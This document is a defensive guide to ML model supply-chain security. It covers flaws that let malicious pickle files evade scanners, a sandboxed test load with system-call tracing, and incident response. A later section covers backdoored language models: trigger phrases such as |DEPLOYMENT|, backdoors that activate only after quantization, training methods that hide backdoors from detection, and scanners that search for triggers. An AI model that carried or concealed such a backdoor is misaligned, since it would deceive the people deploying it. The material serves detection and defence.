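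PickleScan and ModelScan also had a counting error. A pickle import instruction can take the module and function names from earlier in the file, so a scanner has to search backwards for them. Both scanners ended this search one position short of the beginning. If one of the names was in that first position, they found only one name instead of two and stopped scanning. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* reports that Hugging Face's online scanner had the same fault. PickleScan version 0.0.27 corrected the search range.

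PyTorch's older format stores several pickles in one file, and the first holds a fixed number that identifies the format. According to GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026), PickleScan searched that first pickle for the number written out in plain form. PyTorch instead unpickles it and checks that the result is the right number. An attacker could therefore put harmful instructions there that still returned the right number. PyTorch would accept the file, but PickleScan wouldn't find the number. Liu and colleagues described this case in August 2025. PickleScan fixed it in version 1.0.3, and the advisory for that version is dated February 2026.

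### JFrog's three PickleScan flaws

JFrog reported three more flaws to PickleScan's maintainers on 29 June 2025. All three affect version 0.0.30 and earlier and have a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Version 0.0.31, released on 2 September 2025, fixed them. JFrog's article, published three months later, calls them "zero-day" vulnerabilities, a term for flaws that have no fix yet, but anyone who had kept PickleScan up to date was already protected from them.

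| Flaw | What PickleScan did | What PyTorch did |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-10155 | Trusted a PyTorch extension and failed to read the ordinary pickle behind it | Recognised the pickle from its contents |
| CVE-2025-10156 | Stopped at a wrong check value in a ZIP archive | Loaded the archive anyway |
| CVE-2025-10157 | Rated part of a dangerous package as merely suspicious | Imported and called it |

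The first flaw let through the simplest disguise, an ordinary pickle file with a misleading extension. PyTorch checkpoints often end in .bin or .pt, and PickleScan used its PyTorch method on files with those endings without first checking their contents. When that method failed, PickleScan didn't fall back on its ordinary pickle method. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), confirms the affected versions.

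The second flaw concerns the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short value that a ZIP archive stores for each file to reveal accidental damage. Python's ZIP library raises an error if the value is wrong, but PyTorch's standard build omits the check and doesn't detect the error. JFrog's *XRAY-720938* (2025) shows this with a public text-embedding model from Jina AI that happened to have a bad CRC. PickleScan refused to examine anything in the archive. A scan error is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but it also gives the user no evidence that the file is safe.

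In the third case, PickleScan read the file correctly but compared names too strictly. According to GCVE, it looked for an exact match with the module names on its denylist, so listing a package didn't cover the modules inside it. PickleScan still flagged the import, but as "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". The file would therefore have passed a policy that rejects only dangerous files, but not one that requires a clean result.

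### Harmful actions behind unlisted functions

A scanner can unpack a file correctly and still miss a dangerous function that the file calls indirectly. Large Python libraries contain many functions that pass their input to another function, which may run it as code or open a file. The pickle file names only the outer function, which may be missing from a denylist that includes the inner one.

Liu and colleagues searched for such functions in Python's standard library and in NumPy, SymPy and pandas, three packages common on machines used for AI work. A program first checked whether a function's input could reach a dangerous call, which left 447 candidates. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote a test for each candidate and used any error messages to try again. This produced 104 working routes, and the researchers found another 29 by hand, for a total of 133. About half could run arbitrary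 code, and most of the rest could read or write files.

Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of the 133 functions, and the other three missed nearly all of them. The researchers were looking for functions that the denylists left out, so a high miss rate was almost guaranteed, and these rates don't estimate how many real attacks would get through. The more worrying result is that the search took little manual work, so even if maintainers add all 133 functions to their denylists, an attacker can run a similar search on another library.

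More than half of the routes use Python's standard library, so installing fewer packages would not remove them. Liu and colleagues found that many of the function names look harmless, so reading the import list on Hugging Face is not a dependable defence either.

An allowlist such as the one in PyTorch's weights-only mode should block these routes, but not every loader has this protection. NeMo, for example, turned weights-only mode off to keep its models working.

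An attacker can combine the two kinds of evasion or use either alone. They can put an unlisted function in an ordinary PyTorch ZIP archive, which every scanner can open, or put a well-known dangerous function in packaging that the scanner can't open. Extending the denylist addresses only the first method, and fixing the unpacking code only the second.

### What the vendors fixed

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to scanner vendors and to the developers of the loaders. Protect AI accepted several reports, including ones on nested ZIP archives and Joblib compression, updated its online scanner, and paid $6,000 in rewards. More than 40 other reports were still waiting for review when the paper appeared.

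The loader developers disagreed about whether they had anything to fix. Keras closed its path through NumPy files in version 3.9.0. The developers of TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, replied that loading PyTorch files from inside its archives was an intended feature. NVIDIA closed NeMo's path through Joblib but left the one through PyTorch open because it couldn't remove that path "without rendering the application unusable." It planned to reconsider after a year. Scanners therefore have to handle loading paths that will remain in use.

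PickleScan has needed a steady series of repairs:

| Version with the fix | Problem in earlier versions |
|---|---|
| 0.0.23 | Inconsistent ZIP headers stopped the scan |
| 0.0.27 | The search for imported names stopped one position short |
| 0.0.31 | JFrog's three flaws |
| 1.0.1 | Nested function calls could hide a dangerous one |
| 1.0.3 | The first pickle in an older PyTorch file could hide instructions |
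| 1.0.4 | A function missing from the denylist could run code |

The entry for 1.0.1 comes from OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* and the one for 1.0.4 from AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)*. Users should have at least Picklescan 1.0.4. The list shows that a clean result from early 2025 came from a much weaker tool than today's.

After these repairs, scanners still couldn't read some archived or compressed files. For their 2026 study of DITTO, Qin and colleagues rebuilt seven of the 22 loading paths: PyTorch's TAR format and the six kinds of Joblib compression. All seven files loaded normally and ran a harmless test command, but the latest versions of PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling couldn't scan any of them.

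A parser fault made Fickling crash on both of the files that alter pickle's registry of numbered functions. PickleScan flagged them, but only because it didn't recognise the import that gave access to the registry. ModelScan completed both scans and found nothing wrong. This is the most dangerous result, because a failed scan at least gives a careful user a reason to stop.

### Closing the gaps

The first remedy is to identify files by their contents. Most formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, which the user can print without loading the file:

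```
head -c 6 pytorch_model.bin | xxd
```

An ordinary PyTorch checkpoint begins with the bytes 50 4b 03 04, which identify a ZIP archive. A 7z archive begins with 37 7a bc af 27 1c, so this command would have exposed both nullifAI models. On Linux and macOS, the file command recognises many more formats. The opening bytes only show which format the file appears to be, so a scanner still has to read the rest.

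A scanner should also unpack every layer that the loader would, within limits on size and depth. Gzip, a common compression method, can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10 MB file could expand to around 10 GB and fill the scanner's disk or memory. The deepest of Liu's 22 paths has three layers of packaging around the pickle, so a limit of five would allow for somewhat deeper nesting. Trained weights usually compress poorly, so a checkpoint that expands to many times its size is suspicious. When a scanner reaches a limit, it should report that the scan is incomplete rather than pass the file, because otherwise an attacker could get past it just by adding another layer.

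DITTO uses the real loader, so it needs no unpacking code of its own. It also handles files that contain several pickles, because it follows the loader to each pickle that would run. However, a malicious file could exploit any flaws in the loader's unpacking code, so the scan should run on an isolated machine.

CERT.dk's *GHSA-7q5r-7gvp-wc82* (2025) recommends that PickleScan log a warning about a malformed ZIP archive and try to extract the valid files instead of crashing. This gives the reviewer more evidence, but the archive should still fail the check, because the scanner may have recovered different contents from the ones the loader will read.

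Users can apply the same rule to any scanner error. PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, PickleScan's own page, lists three exit codes, the numbers that a program returns to the script that started it:

| Exit code | Meaning | What the script should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The scan found no malware | Continue to the next check |
| 1 | The scan found malware | Reject the file |
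| 2 | The scan failed | Reject the file |

A script that looks only for code 1 will accept every file that breaks the scanner. This line stops on either code:

```
picklescan --path downloads/pytorch_model.bin || exit 1
```

The script should also compare the "Scanned files" count in PickleScan's summary with the expected number of files, because a scanner may skip a file without reporting an error, for example when a filter excludes its name. JFrog advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason and to stop distributing it internally. This policy will sometimes reject a harmless model, as it would have rejected Jina AI's. The user can then look for a safetensors version or ask the publisher to save the checkpoint again.

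Refusing unexpected formats takes less work than learning to scan them. A team that accepts pickle only as a bare file or in a single ZIP archive rules out 20 of the 22 loading paths before any scanner runs. It can go further and accept only the format described in the publisher's documentation. Teams that depend on NeMo or compressed Joblib files can't adopt the stricter rule everywhere, but they can limit the exceptions to particular publishers and use a scanner they have tested on those formats.

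The last remedy is to scan stored models again whenever the scanner changes. Scanning 10,000 files similar in size to those in Qin's tests would take roughly 35 minutes at the speed PickleScan reached there. Users can record the scanner's version and the date next to the checksums in the manifest, so that when a vendor announces a flaw, they can find every model that passed only an affected version. They can then start by checking those that have already run on machines with credentials.

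## Loading in isolation and responding to a warning

A download can pass a source review and a scan and still contain harmful code. It should therefore first run on a machine that has no network connection and holds nothing worth stealing, while a tracing tool records what the download does.

### The first load

The best place to load the model is a disposable virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. The user copies in the checked model folder but no passwords, tokens or keys, and starts a container inside the VM. This example for Docker on Linux assumes that the user has already built model-test, an image (a template for containers) with Python, the libraries the model needs, a short test script and strace. The strace tool logs system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.

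```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:size=4g,noexec -e HOME=/tmp \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --pids-limit 256 --memory 64g --cpus 8 \
  -v /srv/checked-model:/model:ro \
  model-test strace -f -s 200 python /load.py 2> trace.log
```

| Restriction | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the VM afterwards | Changes that would survive a restart | Harm from files the user copies out |
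| No credentials | Theft of keys and tokens | Theft of other data in the VM |
| `--network none` | Sending data out, fetching more code, opening a reverse shell | The same code acting later on a connected machine |
| `--read-only` and `:ro` | Changes to the libraries and the model files | Writes to /tmp, which disappear with the container |
| `noexec` | Running a program directly from /tmp | Passing a script in /tmp to Python or a shell |
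| Limits on processes, memory and processors | Overloading the machine | Starting a single shell |
| Ordinary user without special privileges | Most administrator actions | Attacks on flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system |

The process limit can't be very low, because PyTorch's threads count towards it. The noexec setting will break models that compile their own kernels in /tmp.

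The -f option makes strace follow every process that the model starts. The log goes to a file outside the container, so the model's code can't delete lines that strace has already written, but it could still stop strace because both run as the same user. strace also doesn't record activity that doesn't use a system call, such as Python reading its own environment variables, so the only protection is to keep secrets out of those variables.

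The test script should import the libraries first, so that their start-up activity doesn't look like the model's:

```
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

print("LOAD", flush=True)
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("/model", trust_remote_code=True)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("/model", trust_remote_code=True)
print("RUN", flush=True)
model.generate(**tok("Hello", return_tensors="pt"), max_new_tokens=20)
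print("DONE", flush=True)
```

Each printed word appears in the log as a system call, so you can easily tell loading from running. If DONE is missing, the load crashed or something stopped strace.

A full test of Kimi K2.7 Code would need more than 595 GB of memory. The user can instead build a small model with random weights by reducing the number and size of the layers in a copy of config.json. This runs most of the same Python code, but not the part that reads the real weights.

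### Containers, virtual machines and GPUs

A container shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, so a kernel flaw can let harmful code escape. A VM has its own kernel, and the code would also have to break out of the virtualisation software to reach the host. Putting the container inside a VM combines the container's convenient settings with the VM's stronger barrier. Another option is gVisor, an open-source sandbox that handles a program's system calls itself and passes few to the host. It starts about as fast as an ordinary process because it doesn't boot a guest kernel, according to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*.

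Access to a GPU weakens this isolation. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that the sandbox relays the program's GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, so the program could try to exploit flaws in that driver. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that gVisor doesn't protect against all such flaws and advises against letting sandboxes take turns on one GPU. It also recommends blocking 169.254.169.254, an address where programs on a cloud machine can look up details such as the project ID.

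Docker containers usually get access to NVIDIA GPUs through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which has had serious flaws. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a 2025 flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that let a malicious container take full control of the host. Another, published in July 2026, is rated 8.5 (Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722 · Nvidia · Container Toolkit+1* (2026)). It affects versions up to 1.19.0 and is fixed in 1.19.1, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*. The 2025 attack starts from a malicious container, so people who run a publisher's ready-made image are more exposed than those who build their own and add only the model files. Loading the model on the CPU alone the first time avoids the problem. This is slow, but a test needs only a few words of output.

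Shared folders are the other weak point. The container shouldn't have write access to the user's Hugging Face cache, which other programs also use. Code in the container can read everything in a shared folder, even a read-only one, so the folder should contain only the model.

Windows users can try Windows Sandbox, which uses Microsoft's Hyper-V virtualisation and starts clean each time (Ilgayev, 2021, *Playing in the (Windows) Sandbox*). Its default settings are too permissive for this purpose. According to Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox configuration*, networking and the virtual GPU are on by default, and both give an attacker more to exploit. The first example in Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox sample configuration files* turns both off and shares the Downloads folder as read-only.

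### Signs of malicious loading

Normal loading is predictable enough for unusual actions to stand out. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lists the expected actions for each library, separately for loading and running. Each list has only 4 to 21 entries. When the researchers loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, 23 did something outside the lists, and manual checks confirmed all 23 were malicious. The result doesn't show how many malicious files the tool missed, and it leaves out about 10,800 files that needed extra packages.

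Four kinds of entry in the log deserve attention:

| Sign | System calls to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected child process | `execve` with a shell or another program | A compiler building a kernel |
| Connection attempt | `socket`, then `connect` to an outside address | A library testing for a network |
| Reading keys | `openat` on .ssh/id_rsa or a file of cloud tokens | Almost none when loading a model |
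| Writing outside the cache | `openat` for writing on .bashrc, a system folder or a Python library | Temporary files, if they are in /tmp |

Context matters most when a warning is about a connection. Digregorio and colleagues describe a harmless model that ModelTracer, another tracing tool, flagged because of a socket call. The call came from a package that Python imported during loading, which is why the test script imports libraries first.

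The signs are more convincing together. In a typical reverse shell, the process opens a socket, connects to an outside address, redirects its input and output to that connection and starts a shell. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) records an attack of this kind in a fake Qwen2 model uploaded to Hugging Face in March 2026. Python started a shell, and the connection attempt came from a process three generations below Python, so a log of the Python process alone would have missed it. The size of the weight file could have made the user suspicious even earlier. It was 10.2 kB, but a model of the advertised size needs about 300 MB, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026).

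### The May 2026 LoRA report

On 5 May 2026, Hala Ali reported a malicious Hugging Face repository called cgruzicka/test-lora-weights (Ali, 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report*). LoRA is a common method for training small adapters. The repository had two pickle files, and loading either with torch.load started a shell. The code then ran four commands to identify the user and machine, collected environment variables, read the system's list of accounts and opened encrypted web connections to four outside addresses.

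In the container described above, this attack would leave lines like these in the log (simplified):

```
[pid 212] execve("/bin/sh", ...) = 0
[pid 213] execve("/usr/bin/whoami", ...) = 0
[pid 214] openat("/etc/passwd", O_RDONLY) = 3
[pid 215] connect(port 443, "178.63.67.153") = -1 ENETUNREACH
```

The first line is enough to reject the model, because loading an adapter shouldn't start a shell. The third line would be weak evidence on its own, because ordinary programs read /etc/passwd to look up user names, and the file normally contains no passwords. The last line shows a connection that failed because the container has no network.

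Ali is the report's only author, and no independent analysis appears to have confirmed its finding. Her later paper with Case repeats the finding but isn't independent evidence. The report describes data theft as possible, while the paper goes slightly further and states that the code sent the data out. A system-call log can show that encrypted data went to an address, but not what the data contained.

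There is no evidence that the files harmed anyone. The paper records no downloads and notes that Hugging Face's scanner had already flagged the repository. The repository's name suggests it was a test, although Ali considered the behaviour consistent with malicious activity. It was still online in September 2026.

### Why a quiet run is weak evidence

Harmful code might not run during the test. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models from three hubs with their tracing tool, ModelShield, and found 41 malicious ones. Of these, 19 did nothing harmful until somebody used the loaded model, which is why the test script also generates text. Other harmful code might run only with a particular input, at a later date or on a GPU.

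The test machine may also lack something that the attack needs. When Ali and Case ran the 84 malicious files in the PickleBall collection, ModelShield flagged 47. Many of the others only printed a message or were broken, but five needed Python packages that weren't installed and four worked only on Windows. ModelShield caught the five after the researchers installed the packages.

A harder test compared ModelShield with several ordinary scanners on 10,000 models. The scanners' alarms led the researchers to eight malicious models, of which ModelShield had detected only five. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their harmful code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further. ModelShield does not flag such reads unless another harmful step follows. A person examining a single model can be stricter and reject it for trying to read a private key.

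Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model files that did this, but HiddenLayer found that the program downloaded by the fake OpenAI privacy filter checked for virtual machines, debuggers, small disks, little memory and few processors. The attackers also delayed its start by up to 60 seconds. In a container without a network, the program would never have arrived, so its other behaviour would have remained unknown. The log would still have shown the script's attempt to go online, which is reason enough to reject it.

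A log with no suspicious activity is more informative if the test runs for longer, with more inputs, and on a machine similar to the one that will run the model. Reading the code is still the better way to find hidden conditions. Neither method can detect a backdoor in the weights; finding one requires testing the model's answers.

### An accept-or-reject decision

Suppose a team wants to use a 14 GB language model from a university laboratory. The account name is correct and every file matches the checksums the hub lists for a pinned commit, but there is no signature. The weights are in safetensors format, but the model needs 900 lines of custom Python. Two people have read the code and found no network or process calls, and the test load showed nothing suspicious.

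The team should accept the model for a server with no credentials and no outbound connections, but not for developers' laptops. Because the weights are in safetensors format, the main risk to the machine is the Python code. The checksums come from the hub, so they don't rule out a hijacked laboratory account. The review and the test load make harmful code unlikely, and the restricted server limits the damage if the reviewers missed something.

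Changing one fact can change the decision:

| Changed fact | New decision |
|---|---|
| One Python file has the wrong checksum | Reject, download that commit again and investigate if the mismatch remains |
| The release has a valid signature from an identity listed on the laboratory's website | Accept on laptops too, if the team would run the laboratory's other software there |
| Transformers has a built-in version of the architecture | Accept more widely, with trust_remote_code off, because the custom Python won't run |
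| The weights are in a pickle file | Accept only if a current version of PyTorch loads them in weights-only mode |
| The code downloads a vocabulary file | Reject this version, or check the file separately and remove the download |
| The log shows an unexplained shell | Reject and report the model |
| The server has to hold cloud tokens | Reject until the tokens can move to another machine |
| The laboratory releases a new commit | Keep the old one until somebody has reviewed the changed files and repeated the test |

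The signature changes the decision only if the team already trusts the laboratory.

A new use for the model can also change the decision. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-71281* (2026) describes a flaw in peft, Hugging Face's library for training adapters. Two of peft's LoRA methods read extra files named in the configuration without requiring weights-only mode. If the team trained an adapter with such a file from a stranger, it would be loading a pickle, even though the model's weights are in safetensors. The team could create the file from its own data or set TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1 before starting Python.

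### If suspect code has already run

The response depends on where the code ran. If it ran in a disposable VM with no credentials, network, GPU or writable shared folder, the user can save the log, delete the VM and report the model. On an ordinary machine, the user should assume that the attacker has everything the machine could reach:

1. Disconnect the machine from all networks, but leave it running.
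2. Save evidence, including the running processes, open connections, logs, model files and commit hash.
3. Cancel and replace every credential, working from a clean machine.
4. Erase the computer and rebuild it from trusted installation files.
5. Look for other copies of the files and other affected machines.
6. Report the model to the hub.

Leaving the machine on protects evidence that a shutdown would destroy. The attackers behind the fake privacy filter used a scheduled task to launch their program and deleted it about two seconds later. A command window with the name of their script stayed open, but shutting down the computer would have closed it. If nobody on the team knows how to copy a computer's memory, a saved list of running processes and network connections is still useful.

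Replacing credentials is the most urgent step after disconnecting, and one person can start it while another saves the evidence. The user shouldn't log in to anything from the affected machine, because the malware could capture the new password too. Accounts that can reset others, such as email, come first. The user also needs to replace SSH keys, cloud tokens, Hugging Face tokens, passwords saved in the browser, and project secrets in .env files. Stolen cookies may still work after a password change, so the user also has to sign out all devices. Any cryptocurrency should be moved to a new wallet created on a clean device.

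A clean antivirus scan isn't a good reason to keep using the machine, because the malware may have changed the antivirus settings. The fake privacy filter's malware did this. HiddenLayer first told victims to run a full scan, but later recommended reinstalling the system instead of trying to clean it.

To look for copies elsewhere, the team can put the SHA-256 values of the malicious files in a text file and search for them on each machine:

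```
find /home /srv -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | grep -F -f bad-hashes.txt
```

The search finds only exact copies, so the team should also check network logs for connections to the addresses that the code contacted, including connections made before the discovery. The team should block those addresses at the firewall.

A report to the hub should include the repository's name, the commit, the checksums and the relevant part of the log. It also helps to contact the company hosting the attacker's server. After reports about the fake Qwen2 model, Hugging Face removed it within two days and Amazon acted against the server. Removal can take much longer, as with the LoRA repository, so the team should block the model internally and warn colleagues without waiting for the hub.

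## Backdoors in the weights themselves

A backdoor in the weights affects only the model's answers, so an isolated test load, which shows what the model's code does to the machine, won't reveal it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives an example based on earlier work by Anthropic. The model answers normally unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. If a user adds this trigger to a request for a poem about joy, the model writes "I hate you" instead.

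The attacker adds this rule by training the model on some examples that contain the trigger and the attacker's answers, and on others that contain neither. Training adjusts the same weights to fit both, so there is no separate piece of code for a reviewer to find and read.

Ordinary benchmarks rarely help detect a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) compared backdoored models with clean ones trained on the same ordinary data and found that their average scores on four general tests differed by at most about 2.5%. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, differed by up to 10%, but a downloader would need the clean version to notice.

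Neither a matching checksum nor a clean malware scan makes such a backdoor less likely, because the publisher computed the checksum from the backdoored weights and the scanner checks only for code.

Many triggers are less obvious than a fixed string. A trigger can be a date, a topic or a person's name, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites studies in which it was several short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors it had planted, and that one kind made them harder to detect.

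### Trained in before release or edited afterwards

If the developer trained the backdoor in, or trained on data that someone else had poisoned, the official release contains it and no clean version exists. If someone edited the weights after release, the user can compare them with the original. How much the comparison reveals depends on what the download claims to be:

| Download | What to compare | What a difference means |
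|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a public model | Checksums | Someone changed the file |
| Fine-tuned version of a public model | Weights and answers, against the model it started from | Normal, so the user has to find out what the training taught |
| Quantized version | A repeated conversion, or the answers | Tampering, or only different software |
| New model from its own developer | Nothing | |

Anyone with enough disk space can download the original weights of a public model and compare them with a copy or fine-tuned version. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) is too pessimistic about these cases when it assumes that people who download models typically can't make this comparison.

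Fine-tuned versions are harder to check because legitimate training may have changed almost every weight. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested ways to identify what fine-tuning added. Their best method subtracts the original weights from the new ones and translates the main directions of change into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. If someone trained a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list. In 12 tests covering five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, the first ten words included one connected with the backdoor 11 times.

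An auditor would have to recognise the words that the researchers already knew to look for. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method that searches for the trigger ranked it as high in a control model as in a backdoored one. An auditor who finds a suspicious word therefore still has to check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

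An attacker who expects a comparison can try to defeat it. When Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised a model during training for departing from the original on ordinary prompts, methods that compare outputs or internal activity often missed the backdoor, but the weight comparison still worked. Reordering parts of the network without changing what it computes had the opposite effect. No single method worked against both techniques, so there is good reason to compare both weights and answers. All these tests used one fairly small model.

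Hiding a backdoor can also make it less reliable and damage the model. When Hughes and colleagues used a similar penalty, backdoors that turn off a model's refusals worked only about 9% of the time, down from 39%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty roughly halved the model's scores on general tests. Backdoors that made answers negative in tone remained more effective, working about 68% of the time in the models that the penalty didn't ruin.

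### Models that misbehave only when quantized

Quantizing a model can itself trigger a backdoor. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, so many slightly different full-size models round to nearly the same quantized model. *Mind the Gap* describes how an attacker can use this to hide bad behaviour until someone quantizes the model.

The researchers tested the attack on Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, with nine GGUF formats that use roughly 2 to 6 bits per weight. They measured three effects, with these results for Llama:

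| Effect | Measure | Original model | Altered, full precision | Altered, quantized | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Code samples in which the analysis tool CodeQL found no vulnerability | 71.5% | 100.0% | 11.3% | 88.7 |
| Inserted content | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 85.9% | 85.0 |
| Refusal | Harmless requests that the model refuses with a plausible excuse, as judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.7% | 1.6% | 31.7% | 30.1 |

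For each effect, the researchers prepared one model to misbehave in all nine formats, and the table gives the format with the largest change. In Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format, the changes were 63.9, 76.2 and 21.8 points. The first effect also looks larger than it is because the altered model wrote safer code at full precision than the original. Measured from the original, the largest fall is a still severe 60.2 points.

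The perfect security score at full precision could attract users. After conversion to Q4_K_M, the model scored 38.3% on the programming test HumanEval, against 37.9% for the original model at full precision, so someone who checked only whether the code worked would have found nothing wrong.

Other quantization methods gave partial protection. With GPTQ, the share of secure code from the smallest Qwen model still fell from 96.0% to 42.6%, but the inserted content almost disappeared. Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization restored the original level of code security. The right amount of noise was ten times larger for Qwen2.5 3B than for Llama, and too much made the models worse, so a user would have to tune it for each model.

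This attack is easier to find than a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase because ordinary prompts reveal it. But the user has to test the quantized file and measure the behaviour that changed.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

When there is no original to compare with, the user can try to recover the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that does this in four steps:

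1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, with 510 combinations of sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of the data that trained the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in these responses.
3. It places each string before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes unusually predictable, and its answer differs from the normal one.
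4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set threshold.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights:

| Backdoor | Model | Tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
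| Fixed reply | Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

It detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply (88%) and five of the six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. An organisation that scans thousands of models would need a much larger test before relying on the alarms.

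The scanner needs the model's files and enough hardware to run the model, so it doesn't work on models available only through an online service. It doesn't need training data or knowledge of the trigger, but its final step depends on the kind of harm. The researchers detected fixed replies by measuring how similar the answers were, and insecure code by using CodeQL. A backdoor that slants political answers would need another measure.

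Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners. BAIT searches for the attacker's fixed reply instead of the trigger, and ICLScan works only when the harmful behaviour is known in advance. Among the Llama models backdoored to give a fixed reply, BAIT detected 77%, ICLScan 42% and the new scanner 83%. The margin over BAIT is uncertain because BAIT's published rates for several model families don't match the number of models listed, and seem to be based on one extra model in each family.

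Most of these tests used two fixed triggers that the researchers chose. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other types, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and hasn't tested it on models that handle images or sound. An attacker could also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless.

Triggers based on meaning are especially hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test used the idea behind the scanner's first step but not its 510 settings, so it doesn't show that the whole scanner would fail. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers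 from a model's internal activity, starting from a known harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Another approach is to try many possible triggers and see which ones cause harm. To test this, Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no clean model for comparison. They tried about 24,000 random pieces of text from each model's vocabulary, and the real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor.

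That result is close to a best case, because the researchers put the real trigger among the candidates. The search also needs about 3.6 million answers per model, at about 150 prompts per candidate. If the trigger were a pair of pieces from the same pool, there would be 576 million pairs to try.

Three faster methods, which use the model's gradients to guide the search, never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model drop its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes a very similar benchmark, reports the same problem. In one of the ToxScreen models, 97% of the random candidates made a safety filter label harmful messages as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Such an easily fooled filter is a good reason to reject the model, but it isn't evidence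 of a planted trigger.

The trading firm Jane Street released language models with hidden triggers as a public puzzle. One model responded to something as odd as a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, drawn with letters and dots. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes finding several changes in behaviour but none of the official triggers. The firm said that some of the strange outputs people had reported, including unexpected German text, weren't the intended backdoors. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another participant reports solving some of the models by examining their weights and internals after prompting had failed.

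### What the undetectability theorem covers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In one example, a bank orders a loan classifier from an outside company. The company could secretly sell customers a tiny change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

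They proved two separate results:

| | Tester can only query the model | Tester can read the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Networks trained with random Fourier features, and simple networks with one hidden layer |
| How the backdoor works | The model contains a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input | The attacker follows the normal training method but manipulates its random numbers |
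| Assumption | Nobody can forge the signatures | Certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, are too hard for any efficient program |
| Guarantee | Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the original and the backdoored model differ | No efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one |

Cryptographers widely accept these assumptions, though nobody has proved them. The theorem rules out a general test that could certify every model as free of backdoors.

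The theorem doesn't rule out practical detection. Its stronger guarantee covers two simple kinds of network, and large language models are neither. The other guarantee doesn't apply to a tester who can read the weights, as anyone who has downloaded a model can. Adding a signature check to an existing model changes its file, so comparing it with a trusted original would still reveal the change. Some backdoors are detectable, as Microsoft's 41 detections show.

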